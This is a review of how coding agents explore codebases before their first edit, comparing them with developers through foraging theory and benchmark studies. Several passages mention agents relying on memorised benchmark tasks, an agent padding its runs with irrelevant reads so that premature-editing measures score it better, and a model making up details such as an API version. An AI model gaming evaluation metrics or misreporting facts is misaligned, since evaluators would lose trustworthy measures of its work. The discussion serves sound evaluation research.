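Developers would sometimes be disappointed even if their estimates were right on average, because they pick the option that looks best, and that option is more likely than the others to be overrated. The errors still matter, because a developer will leave a file too early if they expect too much from the next one, or stay too long if they expect too much from the current one.

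### Leaving a region is different from stopping

The marginal value theorem specifies when a searcher should leave one region for another, but not when to stop searching and act. In the worked example, the searcher leaves the first module after two or three reads, then does the same in another module. The formula has no term for the edit that the reading is supposed to improve, so it can never show that editing is better than moving to another module.

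An animal that has to eat every day can reasonably aim for a high long-run rate of food intake, but a programmer fixing a bug wants a correct fix, and facts that don't affect the fix are useless however quickly the programmer finds them. Trae, the agent that changed Django's escape() and overlooked urlize(), could have learned ten more facts about how escape() formats text and still made the same mistake, because the fact it needed was that urlize() reverses that formatting.

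Pirolli and Card recognised that a document's value depends on the larger task it serves, and often lies in how much it improves the outcome of that task. A stopping rule would have to estimate that improvement, which decision theorists call the value of information, and compare it with the time and effort that more reading would take. Production bias could distort the comparison by making reading seem like a delay.

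Foraging models with a stopping point often rely on an outside limit. Pirolli and Card's more detailed model of Scatter/Gather has a deadline, and the four people whose actions they timed had an hour to collect as many relevant documents as possible. In Henley's account, the searcher continues until the information goals are satisfied, but that leaves open how the searcher can tell when this has happened. The RSSOwl study could not show much about this either, because the researchers deliberately chose issues too big to finish in an hour.

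### Applying the theory to language models

Since 2024, researchers have applied foraging theory both to people who use language models and to the models themselves. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour (2024) present *Revisiting Human Information Foraging* as a thought experiment about how people look for information in chatbots, with predictions for later studies to test. They warn that the theory needs testing in each new setting, since research on people using screen readers found no scent-following. A web search shows several pages to choose from, but a chatbot gives one answer, so its user can't see what other information was available.

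Some work on agents uses the theory mainly to describe a design. *Scent of Knowledge* (2025) treats a language model's intermediate reasoning and search queries as changing estimates of scent. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026), which describes a web-browsing agent, defines scent as expected utility. The agent's harness looks for certain kinds of wording in the user's instructions and applies fixed weights, such as 0.80 or 0.90, to choose between opening a browser and running a search. It also discourages the agent from returning to dead ends. That may work well for a broken web page, but the RSSOwl programmers often had good reason to go back to code they had left.

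A model that behaves like a human forager may not be searching the way people do. When people list concepts from memory, they tend to name several related ones and then switch to another group, and studies suggest that this works like foraging. Language models produce similar clusters. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) points out that these clusters could come from a foraging-like process inside the model or could just superficially resemble text written by people.

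West and Dragut (2026) apply the rule for leaving a region in *PatchScout*, a system of language-model agents that collects web pages on a theme. Each region consists of the top results for a search query and the pages reachable from them through a few links. Ten results with eight links per page would lead to about 5,850 pages within three steps, so reading everything is impractical.

PatchScout leaves a region when its yield falls below a baseline, such as a fixed threshold or the average yield of earlier regions. Yield can be measured by the share of pages visited in the region that were relevant, or by the agent's estimate of how likely the most promising unopened links are to lead to relevant pages. Using the estimate is closer to Charnov's theorem, because an average of past results falls more slowly than the value of the next step. In the module example, the fourth read yields only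 1 fact, but the average within the module is still 2.75 facts per read. A searcher who compared that average with the best overall rate of 2 would stay too long.

On four topics, PatchScout found more relevant pages from a wider range of sites than web crawlers and research agents did. West and Dragut contrast this task with answering a question, where an agent stops once it has enough evidence for an answer. PatchScout instead keeps switching regions until its budget runs out. A coding agent's task is more like answering a question, so it needs a way to judge whether it has enough evidence, which even a good rule for switching regions doesn't provide.

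### Does scent carry over to agents reading code?

PFIS estimates scent from words that a person can see before following a link. *GraphScent* (Naagarajan, 2026) tested a related kind of estimate in three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model, using 211 issues from 86 Python projects. Each model received the issue report and a condensed view of one function or class, at most 60 lines long, and rated the code from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (contains the fault).

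Naagarajan tested whether the model would rate code near the fault higher than distractors, which were code elsewhere in the project that shared many words with the report. The scores below give the probability that the model rated the nearby code higher, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Code shown to the model | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
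| The code that needs changing | 0.658 | 0.738 | 0.734 |
| The class or other block that encloses it | 0.643 | 0.713 | 0.719 |
| Code that calls it | 0.600 | 0.641 | 0.623 |
| Other methods in the same class | 0.519 | 0.513 | 0.506 |
| Code that it calls | 0.477 | 0.483 | 0.487 |

Callers and enclosing classes gave the models some scent, but the functions that the faulty code called gave essentially none. Naagarajan attributes this to the fact that a caller often shows the symptom described in the report and passes the work on to the faulty routine, while a helper function looks harmless on its own. Shared words can't explain the result, because the distractors had about twice as much word similarity to the report as the callers did. Hiding the faulty lines when showing the enclosing class also made little difference.

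Word similarity, the measure of scent in PFIS, therefore captures only part of what these models respond to. The models' judgments were also unreliable. Even when shown the code that needed changing, the largest model rated it above a distractor only about 73% of the time. The smallest model gave the top rating to 51% of the distractors in one set of projects and 27% in the other. An agent that stopped searching at the first piece of code to which it gave the top rating would often stop in the wrong place.

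A language model may also have a source of scent that a newcomer to a project lacks, which is memory of the project. Before showing the models any code, Naagarajan gave them the project's name and the issue report and asked for up to five likely files. Where the report didn't name a file that needed changing, the largest model correctly guessed one in 38.7% of tasks from four well-known projects, but in only 11.1% of tasks from a set of less familiar projects with issues from 2025 and 2026. Memory can therefore be much less help to an agent in a private codebase than in a famous one.

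Searching also burdens people and agents differently. A person who closes a file spends no more effort on it, but a file that an agent has read usually stays in its prompt and adds to the computation at each later step. Naagarajan avoids this growing history by having the model judge each piece of code separately, while ordinary software tracks the results and chooses what to show it next.

That software, also called GraphScent, follows the relationships that carried scent, from classes to their methods and from callers to the functions they call. It also corrects for how often each model gives high ratings to irrelevant code. When the faulty code shared few words with the report, this raised how often the largest model found the exact function or class from 12.8% to 23.4%. The search ends after 24 inspections and a final comparison of the six best candidates, whether or not the model has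 seen the code it needs.

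## How do coding agents explore before their first edit, and how does that differ from developers?

GraphScent uses ordinary software to choose which code to show the model next, whereas in most coding agents the model chooses, one command at a time.

### What agents do before they edit

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) follows an agent through django-11999, a bug in Django's code for describing database tables. When a field has a fixed set of choices, Django adds a method that returns the readable label of the current choice, such as get_status_display() for a field called status. The bug made Django replace any method of that name that the user had already written.

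The agent listed the repository's folders, then searched the database code for the pattern `get_.*_display`, in which `.*` stands for any text. The search returned two files. The agent opened one around the matching lines and found that Django installs its own method without checking for an existing one. It looked briefly at the other file, which produces the label, and then identified the fix as adding the missing check. The whole run took 37 actions.

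Most exploration consists of searches and reads like these. For nilenso's *Trajectory shapes*, published in April 2026, a programmer at the software company sorted the actions in 1,460 runs on SWE-bench Pro. The runs date from October 2025, and both models worked in a harness called SWE-agent. Dividing the totals by the 730 runs of each model gives these averages, which cover whole runs and not just the part before the first edit:

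| Actions per run | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword searches | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Reads of a whole file | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Reads of a chosen range of lines | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Reads with a general shell command | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Folder listings | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Runs of a script named as a reproduction or demo | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A reproduction script is a short program that triggers the reported bug. Running it before the edit shows that the agent has understood the symptom, and running it again afterwards shows whether the symptom has gone. nilenso identified these scripts by their file names, so the figure for Sonnet is probably too low. Sonnet ran 3,420 scripts with names containing words such as "test" or "verify". nilenso counted these as checks on a finished edit, but some may have reproduced the bug.

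The table has no row for following imports and calls, because agents usually do this by searching and reading. To find where an imported function comes from, an agent reads the import line and opens the file it names. To find what calls a function, it searches for the function's name. A developer's code editor can often jump straight to these places, whereas a text search also returns unrelated functions with the same name and can miss relevant code. For example, Django builds the name get_status_display from the template get_%s_display, so a search for the exact method name would have missed the faulty line. The agent found it because its search pattern allowed any text in the middle.

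Some practitioners think text search is enough. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), which analyses the writing of four developers, quotes Simon Willison's view that the size of a codebase doesn't matter because agents can follow code through dozens of files with tools like grep, a standard text-search command. This is one experienced user's opinion, and he doesn't say how often agents follow the right path.

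### When the first edit comes

In nilenso's data, Sonnet 4.5 started editing 35% of the way through a run and GPT-5 at 50%. nilenso concludes that Claude edits early and works things out as it goes, while GPT reads first. But Sonnet's runs were longer, averaging 77.5 steps to GPT-5's 59.5, so multiplying the averages puts the first edit at roughly step 27 for Sonnet and step 30 for GPT-5. Over whole runs, Sonnet spent about 38 steps searching, reading and reproducing bugs, and GPT-5 spent about 36.

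Much of the difference in percentages therefore comes from what the models did after the edit. Sonnet kept running tests, sometimes repeating ones that had already passed, while about 40% of GPT-5's runs included no checks. The step numbers are also rough. About a fifth of GPT-5's steps failed, often because it tried to use an editing tool that SWE-agent did not have, and nilenso left failed steps out of its percentages.

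The instructions also affected the order of work. SWE-agent's prompt suggested finding and reading the relevant code, then told the model to write a script that reproduced the error before editing. nilenso also examined sessions in which a developer, Mario Zechner, used newer models to maintain his own project. The first edit came 47% of the way through for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and 63% for GPT-5.4. Zechner's prompt told the models to read all related files in full and not to change anything until he asked, so the prompt, more than the models themselves, may explain why they edited later.

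*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025), an earlier study, found larger differences between agents. Bouzenia and Pradel labelled the actions in 120 runs, 40 from each of three agents. OpenHands, a general-purpose agent, spent about half of the first fifth of its runs exploring and searching. RepairAgent, which used GPT-3.5 to repair Java bugs, spent half of the first fifth writing fixes and running tests. AutoCodeRover typically took about five rounds to search for code, locate the fault and write a fix, and the version in the study did not run tests. The agents used different models, and RepairAgent also had different tasks, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from the harness.

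Bouzenia and Pradel also looked at whether agents used what they found. In AutoCodeRover, about 26% of results had little or no effect on the next action, compared with 5% to 6% in the other two agents. In one typical pattern, the model received new search results and then proposed a fix that used none of them.

Newer models take the same kinds of action, but the number of actions varies widely. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, November 2026) analysed 143,209 runs by 117 models. On 110 recent Python tasks in a common harness, Claude Opus 5 averaged 47.6 actions per run and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8. File reads made up a similar share of each model's actions, at 28% and 30% respectively.

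The number of searches and reads is a poor guide to how much code a model saw. On a task from ytmusicapi, a library for YouTube Music, Opus 5 averaged 25.4 searches and reads per run and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.6. Both models solved the task in all five attempts. In the runs that Badertdinov and Golubev quote, Opus limited a search to its first 20 results, while a single Sol command could return up to 800 lines of a file.

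How models read also varies by version and harness. Claude Opus 4.6 used a command for printing a chosen range of lines in 7% of its reads, and Opus 5 used it in 58%. Opus 4.7 used the harness's own reading tool for about 90% of its reads in Claude Code, compared with 5.5% in the generic harness. Badertdinov and Golubev did not record when each model made its first edit, so we can't tell from their data whether newer models wait longer before editing.

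*CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) has some evidence on timing. It tested five models on 171 tasks that require changes in at least two repositories. In one task, the fix required changing a login service to keep a user's cookies as a list and a separate network gateway to send each cookie on its own. More than half of the reference fixes alter over ten files.

| Model | Tasks resolved | Average steps | Input tokens per task | Cost per task |
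|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.5% | 32.9 | 0.97 million | $0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.3% | 29.2 | 1.31 million | $0.52 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.6% | 152.7 | 17.54 million | $0.29 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 43.9% | 141.7 | 9.74 million | $0.34 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 45.0% | 182.1 | 13.31 million | $0.29 |

(Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes. The total counts the same file again each time the harness sends it back to the model.)

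After reading the trajectories, the researchers concluded that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 found relevant code and started editing earlier, and often made larger edits. DeepSeek and GLM spent longer exploring the repositories, then alternated between small edits and tests. The researchers give no figures for when the edits began, and the step counts in the table don't show this because they include everything the agents did after the first edit.

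### Shell commands or a prepared index

A harness can leave exploration entirely to the model by giving it a shell, a text interface for running commands. The model lists folders, searches for words and prints parts of files. This needs no preparation and always shows the current code, but the model has to work out the project's structure from the output.

Alternatively, the harness can prepare a search index or a code graph of the codebase. To build a search index, the harness splits the code into pieces, often one per function, and a separate model turns each piece into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Pieces with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so when the agent describes what it wants, the harness returns the pieces whose embeddings are closest to that of the description. A code graph records how parts of the code are connected, such as which file contains a function and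 which functions call it. The agent can then follow a link instead of searching for a name. The harness has to keep the index or graph up to date as the agent changes the code.

Existing harnesses mix these approaches. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source harnesses and found that each gave the model between 0 and 37 tools to call. Aider has none because its user directs the navigation, but it builds a map of the repository with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. AutoCodeRover retrieves code through a syntax tree, which records a program's structure. *FastCode* (2026) describes a way to explore with less reading, in which the agent first sees file paths, the number of matches and function names, and then reads code only where these look promising.

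An index changes both what an agent can find and how it asks for it. In *The Devil Is in the Interface* (August 2026), Xu, Saghir and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They gave three models six sets of tools with nearly the same capabilities, and each model attempted each of 65 tasks ten times with each set, for 11,700 runs in all. One set had no index but let the agent ask for code in plain English, and a second copy of the model then searched for it with ordinary shell commands.

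Agents with the plain-English search reached over 11% more of the files likely to be relevant, but they also received more irrelevant material and resolved a similar share of tasks. Being able to ask a general question may therefore explain part of the broader exploration that people attribute to an index. In another set, the agent wrote Python programs instead of issuing separate commands. This cut steps by 41.6% with similar results, which is another reason not to treat a step as a fixed amount of exploration.

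*RepoNav* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a real index with seven models and found that it mainly helped the weaker ones. Qwen2.5-72B found all the needed files in 58.9% of tasks with the shell alone and in 68.0% with the index. For Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model in the test, the share was 83.6% with the shell alone and 82.3% with the index.

### Finding the file but missing the function

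Chai and colleagues also measured how often agents found the right function within a file. Their 560 tasks came from LocBench, a benchmark in which the agent reads an issue report and names the code that needs to change without writing the fix. The table shows how often the agent's top five answers included all the needed files, or all the needed functions, averaged over the seven models.

| What the agent could use | Files found | Functions found | Gap in percentage points |
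|---|---|---|---|
| Shell only | 73.3% | 44.1% | 29.2 |
| Shell and search index | 75.3% | 48.4% | 26.9 |
| The same, plus a tool that lists a file's functions | 75.5% | 50.9% | 24.6 |
| RepoNav | 77.4% | 55.7% | 21.7 |

Some gap between file and function accuracy is unavoidable, because naming the right function also identifies its file, but naming the right file doesn't identify the function. When the agent missed the function, it still had the right file in 44% to 58% of cases, depending on the model and tools.

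Chai and colleagues attribute many of these errors to "premature anchoring", in which an agent settles on a prominent function before checking the others in the same file. In one task from GitPython, a library for working with Git, the search index returned mostly helper functions but not Git.execute, the function in the same file that needed to change.

RepoNav uses the same index but groups the results by file. For each of the top files, it shows up to two functions whose names match the search, a few others from the same file and a short list of functions worth checking. The agent can also ask for an outline of the whole file. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, RepoNav's shorter description led to the right functions in 52.1% of tasks, compared with 47.0% when the agent received a longer description of each file's structure at once. RepoNav used 62,400 tokens per task, about twice the plain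 index's 31,700.

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in submitted fixes. It studied OpenHands with a Claude Sonnet model, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, and Prometheus with GPT-4o or Devstral Medium. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, 72% to 81% of the failed fixes changed all the files that the developers had changed. On SWE-bench Verified, 59% to 67% did, so the agent missed at least one of these files in 33% to 41% of the failures.

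In the same study, only 21% to 34% of the fixes that passed the tests changed all the functions that the developers' fix changed. A bug can often be fixed in more than one place, so some of the answers that LocBench counts as misses might have led to working fixes.

More exploration did not always solve the problem either. In pylint-6258, one of the tasks that Majgaonkar and colleagues examined, a code-checking tool ignored the user's list of files to skip. Prometheus correctly worked out that the tool applied the list too late, but then searched so long for how the tool stores its settings that it reached a limit and never wrote a fix.

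### What happens when familiar code looks unfamiliar

An agent that searches for exactly the right name on its third command may have memorized the project during training. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this by disguising the repositories in SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the issue reports, renamed files, classes and functions, reordered definitions within files, and rewrote some code without changing what it did.

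The renaming was consistent across the code and the issue report. If "Query" became "Ledger" and "Set" became "Suite", the class QuerySet appeared everywhere as LedgerSuite. The harness translated the names in the agent's commands back to the originals before running them. After changing the code itself, the researchers ran the project's tests to check that existing behaviour still worked and that the bug was still there.

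| Model | Resolved, original | Resolved, disguised | Increase in actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 116% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 81% |

Resolve rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The largest fall was Gemini's, and it overstates the typical effect because Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks that models showed the strongest signs of remembering. Among the three models that attempted all 500 tasks, the largest fall was 11.2 points.

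Exploration (searching, reading, moving around the repository and running code to see what it did) made up 81.6% of the extra actions for GPT-5.4-mini and 83.6% for DeepSeek, the two models analysed in detail. On django-11999, the agent could no longer go straight to the relevant folder. It listed all the Python files, searched both code and tests, and kept checking after it had found the faulty code. It submitted the same fix as before, but took 217 actions instead of 37.

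Renaming caused most of the drop in resolve rate. By itself it lowered the rate by 6.0 to 7.4 points in the three models that attempted all the tasks, while rewording the issue reports had little or no effect. This suggests that the agents used names they remembered as shortcuts. But renaming may also have removed clues that would help someone who had never seen Django, since "Ledger" is a poor name for code that queries a database.

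To check whether the disguise made tasks harder in general, the researchers tried it on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model resolved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, and took only 8% more actions with it. This supports the memory explanation, but the resolved tasks may have been easy enough to solve under any names, and a test with so few successes could miss a moderate effect.

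The researchers also tested directly whether models remembered the tasks. They gave models a task's identifier and parts of the issue report, but no code, and people judged whether the answers contained details the model could only have remembered. Each model showed clear signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks.

### How agents and developers differ

The developers in Ko's study spent much of their session on irrelevant code. An agent can print hundreds of lines with one command, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 17.5 million tokens per CrossSWE task for $0.29. Reading an extra file is therefore usually cheap for an agent, although the cost of processing it repeatedly adds up in a long run, and a lot of irrelevant text can crowd out relevant information.

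Within a task, an agent can have the exact text of a file available long after reading it, at least until the harness shortens the conversation. A developer remembers less of the wording and often has to reread the file. Between tasks, developers usually have the advantage, because maintainers keep what they learned from earlier changes, while each benchmark run starts without any record of previous runs. The agent starts out knowing the project only from its training and instructions, and its training may have covered an older version of the code.

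Familiarity with the code is hard to compare between agents and developers. Most of the professionals Roehm and colleagues observed already knew their programs, whereas most laboratory studies used newcomers. An agent working on Django falls somewhere in between. It may recall the name of a class and even part of a past fix, but it has never had to deal with the effects of changing that class.

Agents rely heavily on keyword searches, as the developers in Ko's study did, and misleading names can mislead both. A developer who opens PencilPaint instead of PaintWindow makes much the same kind of mistake as an agent that settles on a prominent function without checking the ones around it. But some agents now search far more broadly than a person could in the same time, and others, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, often succeed after only a few large reads.

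Models vary too much in how they use running code for a simple contrast with developers. When Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised the repositories, running code to investigate its behaviour accounted for 31.4% of DeepSeek's extra actions but only 3.7% of GPT-5.4-mini's. Developers also vary, as the fixers and learners did in Piorkowski's experiment. Agents often have an additional reason to run code because their instructions include reproducing the bug.

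Agents don't face the time pressure that developers do, but they do have limits. CrossSWE stopped each run after 300 steps or $10 of spending. GPT-6.1 Sol used 33 steps on average, so the step limit can't explain why it usually stopped when it did. Its settings may matter more. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from the lowest level they tested to the highest, its searches and reads rose from 14.4 to 27.1 per run.

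nilenso attributes habits such as early editing to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. That is plausible, but recorded actions can't confirm it. An agent that edits early might have acquired something like production bias in training, or it might remember the code or be following its prompt.

### What the comparison can support

A direct test would record developers and agents exploring the same code for the same tasks, but no such study has turned up. *Code with Me or for Me* (2025) compares developers using a coding agent with developers using a simpler assistant, and *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) follows ten experienced developers using GitHub Copilot on an unfamiliar web application. Both study people working with AI tools, so neither shows how an agent's exploration differs from a person's. Bouzenia and Pradel suggest comparing agents'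 actions with those of human experts but do not make the comparison.

The closest evidence compares finished fixes. Majgaonkar and colleagues cite a study by Ceka and colleagues, which found that agents' fixes were usually smaller and more local than people's and took less account of the surrounding code. Too little exploration could explain this, but an agent could also read the surrounding code and still choose a narrow fix.

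The separate studies can't show whether agents or developers read more before editing or start editing sooner. Researchers measured people mostly in minutes and lines of code, but measured agents in steps, each of which can cover one line or 800. The tasks and instructions also differed, and some determined when editing could begin, as when Robillard required developers to investigate for an hour first.

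Other conclusions don't depend on a common unit. Both developers and agents can open the code they need and fail to use it, so a list of opened files can overstate what either learned. Familiarity with the code also seems to reduce how much exploration is necessary. For agents, the evidence comes from comparing the same model on original and disguised code, so it doesn't rely on a comparison with people.

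The missing study may become harder to run. One practitioner quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* now looks only at key parts of the code that agents write. *Beyond the Prompt* adds that the time a developer spends viewing code doesn't show whether they understood it. Researchers would therefore need to test what people and agents had learned before the first edit, as well as record what they opened.

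## Can premature edits be detected from the order of reads and edits?

Several measures of premature editing require only a log of the agent's actions. They are quick to compute over thousands of runs and useful for choosing which runs to examine more closely. They cannot establish that a particular edit was premature, because that depends on what the agent could have learned before making it.

Suppose that an agent has to change a function in file A, and that a correct fix also requires a change in file C. The agent takes nine steps:

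1. Search for the function's name.
2. Read A.
3. Read B.
4. Edit A.
5. Run the tests, which fail.
6. Read C.
7. Edit C.
8. Edit A again.
9. Run the tests, which pass.

The agent learned that C mattered only after a test failed.

### Five measures

One measure is the timing of the first edit, given as a step number or as a share of the run. Here it is step 4, or 44% of the way through. A very low number identifies agents that edit before looking at anything. Among the agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção compared, Claude 3 Opus made its first edit at step 0 on average, while Claude Opus 4.5 waited until about step 9. But in the six agents they examined more closely, the timing barely changed with the size of the fix. Claude 3 Opus edited at step 0 on both simple and complex tasks. The measure is therefore more useful for finding agents that tend to edit early than for finding the tasks where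 editing early did harm.

The share of the run also falls if the agent keeps testing after the edit, as Sonnet 4.5 did in nilenso's data. Nine more tests at the end of the example would cut the share from 44% to 22%. An agent can also delay its first edit by listing folders, without learning anything.

Mehtiyev and Assunção also measure the share of an agent's first ten steps spent editing. This catches early bursts of trial and error. On the task astropy-13579, GPT-4 edited at its first step, then alternated between edits and runtime errors until its 32 steps ran out. The agent in the example spent three of its nine steps editing, or 33%. But an agent that reads ten irrelevant files and then guesses gets a perfect score of 0%, because the measure ignores everything after step ten.

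Reads per edit is the number of file reads divided by the number of edits, which in the example is 3 ÷ 3 = 1.0. Over many sessions, it can be used to detect a lasting change in how an agent works. But it doesn't depend on the order of reads and edits, so three reads after a bad edit count as much as three reads before it. It does depend on how the agent divides up its work, since reads vary in size and an agent can make the same change in one edit or five.

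A low ratio can even be deliberate. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) includes instructions for an agent to read each file or region only once per session. An agent can also raise its ratio by rereading the same file. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) treat it as a warning sign when an agent reads a file three times within ten actions without changing it. They also flag ten or more searches and reads in a row with no edit or test between them, a pattern that would score well on the first three measures.

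Measuring the share of edits to files that the agent has not read can reveal when an agent guesses at a file's contents. In the example, that share is zero because the agent read both A and C before editing them. The measure can't detect when an agent fails to read another file that the edit affects. Trae, which changed Django's escape() and overlooked urlize(), would have passed if it had opened the file it edited. An agent can also pass by viewing one line of each file before editing it. The measure can also raise false alarms, for instance when an agent has seen the relevant lines in search results.

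Finally, repeated edits to one file can indicate trial and error. In the example, the agent's second edit to A corrected its first. But a programmer may plan a change in several stages, so Shu and colleagues count a rapid rewrite as a problem only if a comparison run on the same task didn't need one. Their rule requires the second edit to come within three steps of the first, so it would miss the example, where the edits are four steps apart. An agent can also avoid repeated edits by making one large change, or by making one wrong change and stopping.

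*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) defines a related pattern, "blind editing", as consecutive edits with no test between them. In the example, this definition would flag steps 7 and 8, which the agent made after learning about C, but not step 4.

### Checking the order directly

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) describes a check on the whole sequence of steps. The check labels each step L for locating the fault, P for changing the code or V for validating the change, then compares the sequence with the expected order L, P, V. A run violates this order if it begins with P or never reaches V. The nine-step run becomes LLLPVLPPV, which passes because the check allows an agent to return to an earlier phase.

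The same method records such returns as backtracks, and counts a backtrack after an unsuccessful action as a sign of poor reasoning or tool use. That would flag the failed test at step 5, which none of the five measures does. But the same nine steps could occur whether the first edit was premature or the test was a sensible way to find C. If A contained an obvious reference to C, the agent could have followed it in one step, and the first edit was premature. If nothing in A or B pointed to C, making a trial edit and running the tests may have taken less work than searching the rest of the codebase.

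An agent can also make a run look better by reading files just to raise its score. In the second run below, the agent reads C before editing anything, makes both changes and passes the tests at step 7. In the third, it reads three irrelevant files and then repeats the original mistake.

| Measure | Original run | Reads C first | Reads three irrelevant files first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step of first edit | 4 | 5 | 7 |
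| Share of run at first edit | 44% | 71% | 58% |
| Share of first ten steps spent editing | 33% | 29% | 20% |
| Reads per edit | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Edits to unread files | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Files edited more than once | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For runs shorter than ten steps, the third row uses the whole run. The run with irrelevant reading scores better than the well-informed run on three of the six rows, so rewarding an agent for any of those three measures would be risky.

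### The Claude Code episode of spring 2026

On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, filed a public complaint that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering since its February updates. The complaint drew more than 2,200 reactions within days, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. It cited an analysis of 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 session logs, which came from four projects and ran from 30 January to 1 April. The full text is in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* by benvanik (2026), who supplied the logs and had Claude write the analysis.

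Reads per edit fell from 6.6 in the period up to 12 February to 2.8 by early March, then to 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Over the same three periods, the share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 24.2% and then 33.7%. Claude also rewrote whole files more often, and the user's interruptions rose from 0.9 per thousand tool calls in the first period to 5.9 in the third and 11.4 in the last days of the data.

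According to the analysis, the cause was a reduction in thinking, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. With less thinking, Claude would take the action that required the least effort, which was to edit without reading. Claude Code stopped storing thinking in its logs in early March, so the analysis estimated the length of each thinking block from the length of its attached signature. In 7,146 blocks where both were visible, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971. By this estimate, the median length of thinking had fallen from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February.

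Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on Hacker News (as bcherny) that the setting that hid the thinking changed only what users saw, not the amount of thinking. But he named two other changes that could have reduced it. When Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February, the model began to set the length of its own thinking. On 3 March, Claude Code lowered its default effort setting to medium. Users could change both settings.

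Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, its postmortem of 23 April, traced the wider complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March (a day later than in Cherny's account), Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier thinking in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
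- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its messages short. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The postmortem doesn't discuss reads per edit, but its dates can be compared with the weekly figures in benvanik's analysis.

| Week beginning | Reads per edit | Changes that week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
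| 9 February | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 starts deciding how long to think |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort falls to medium |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Bug starts deleting earlier thinking |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

Most of the decline came before any of the three changes described in the postmortem. The lower effort setting might explain some of the decline in March. The data end less than a week after the bug appeared and two weeks before the instruction to write less.

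The February change to thinking fits the dates better. In a reply about another user's sessions, bcherny reported that Claude had done no thinking on the turns where it made up facts, even though the user had set effort to high. That supports a link between missing thinking and some errors, but those errors were invented details, such as an API version, not edits to unread files.

### Why the ratio could not identify the cause

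Logs from late January predate Opus 4.6, so the "good" period includes work by an earlier model, and the analysis doesn't separate the two models. The early sample is also small. Its percentages imply about 1,160 edits up to 12 February, compared with about 14,900 between 8 and 23 March. Claude had deleted most of the January logs, so the week with 21.8 reads per edit may not be representative.

The user's work changed as well. In February, benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In early March, this grew to five to ten or more sessions at a time across ten projects. A different mix of work can change the ratio of reads to edits even if the agent behaves as before. Suppose an investigation takes 20 reads and 1 edit, while building a feature takes 20 reads and 10 edits. Ten sessions of each give 400 reads and 110 edits, or 3.6 reads per edit. Two investigations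 and 18 features give 400 reads and 182 edits, or 2.2 reads per edit.

Anthropic also changed the harness in version 2.1.75, giving Opus 4.6 a million-token context window by default on several subscription plans. An agent that can keep more files in its prompt has less need to reread them, so its reads per edit could fall even if it knew just as much. The logs don't show whether reads fell for this reason or because the agent became less careful. Rombaut points out that researchers generally can't tell from trajectories whether the model or the harness caused the behavior they observe.

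The figures for unread files are also uncertain, because they count a file as unread if it is missing from Claude's *recent* history. rhizome-lab's *Claude Code Session Log Analysis* mentions "File not read yet" errors, which suggests that Claude Code's editing tool can refuse to change a file the model hasn't opened. Some of the files that benvanik's analysis counted as unread may therefore have been read earlier in the session. The rhizome-lab log, from another user's project, contains 644 reads and 990 edits, a ratio of 0.65. That is lower than in benvanik's worst week, but the figures don't indicate whether the work was bad.

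A better test of the effort setting is to change only that setting and repeat the same tasks, as Badertdinov and Golubev did with a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, in Claude Code. Dividing the share of its actions that were reads by the share that were edits gives approximate reads per edit:

| Effort setting | Reads | Edits | Reads per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 23.2% | 19.9% | 1.2 |
| Medium | 24.3% | 18.0% | 1.4 |
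| High | 23.9% | 17.1% | 1.4 |
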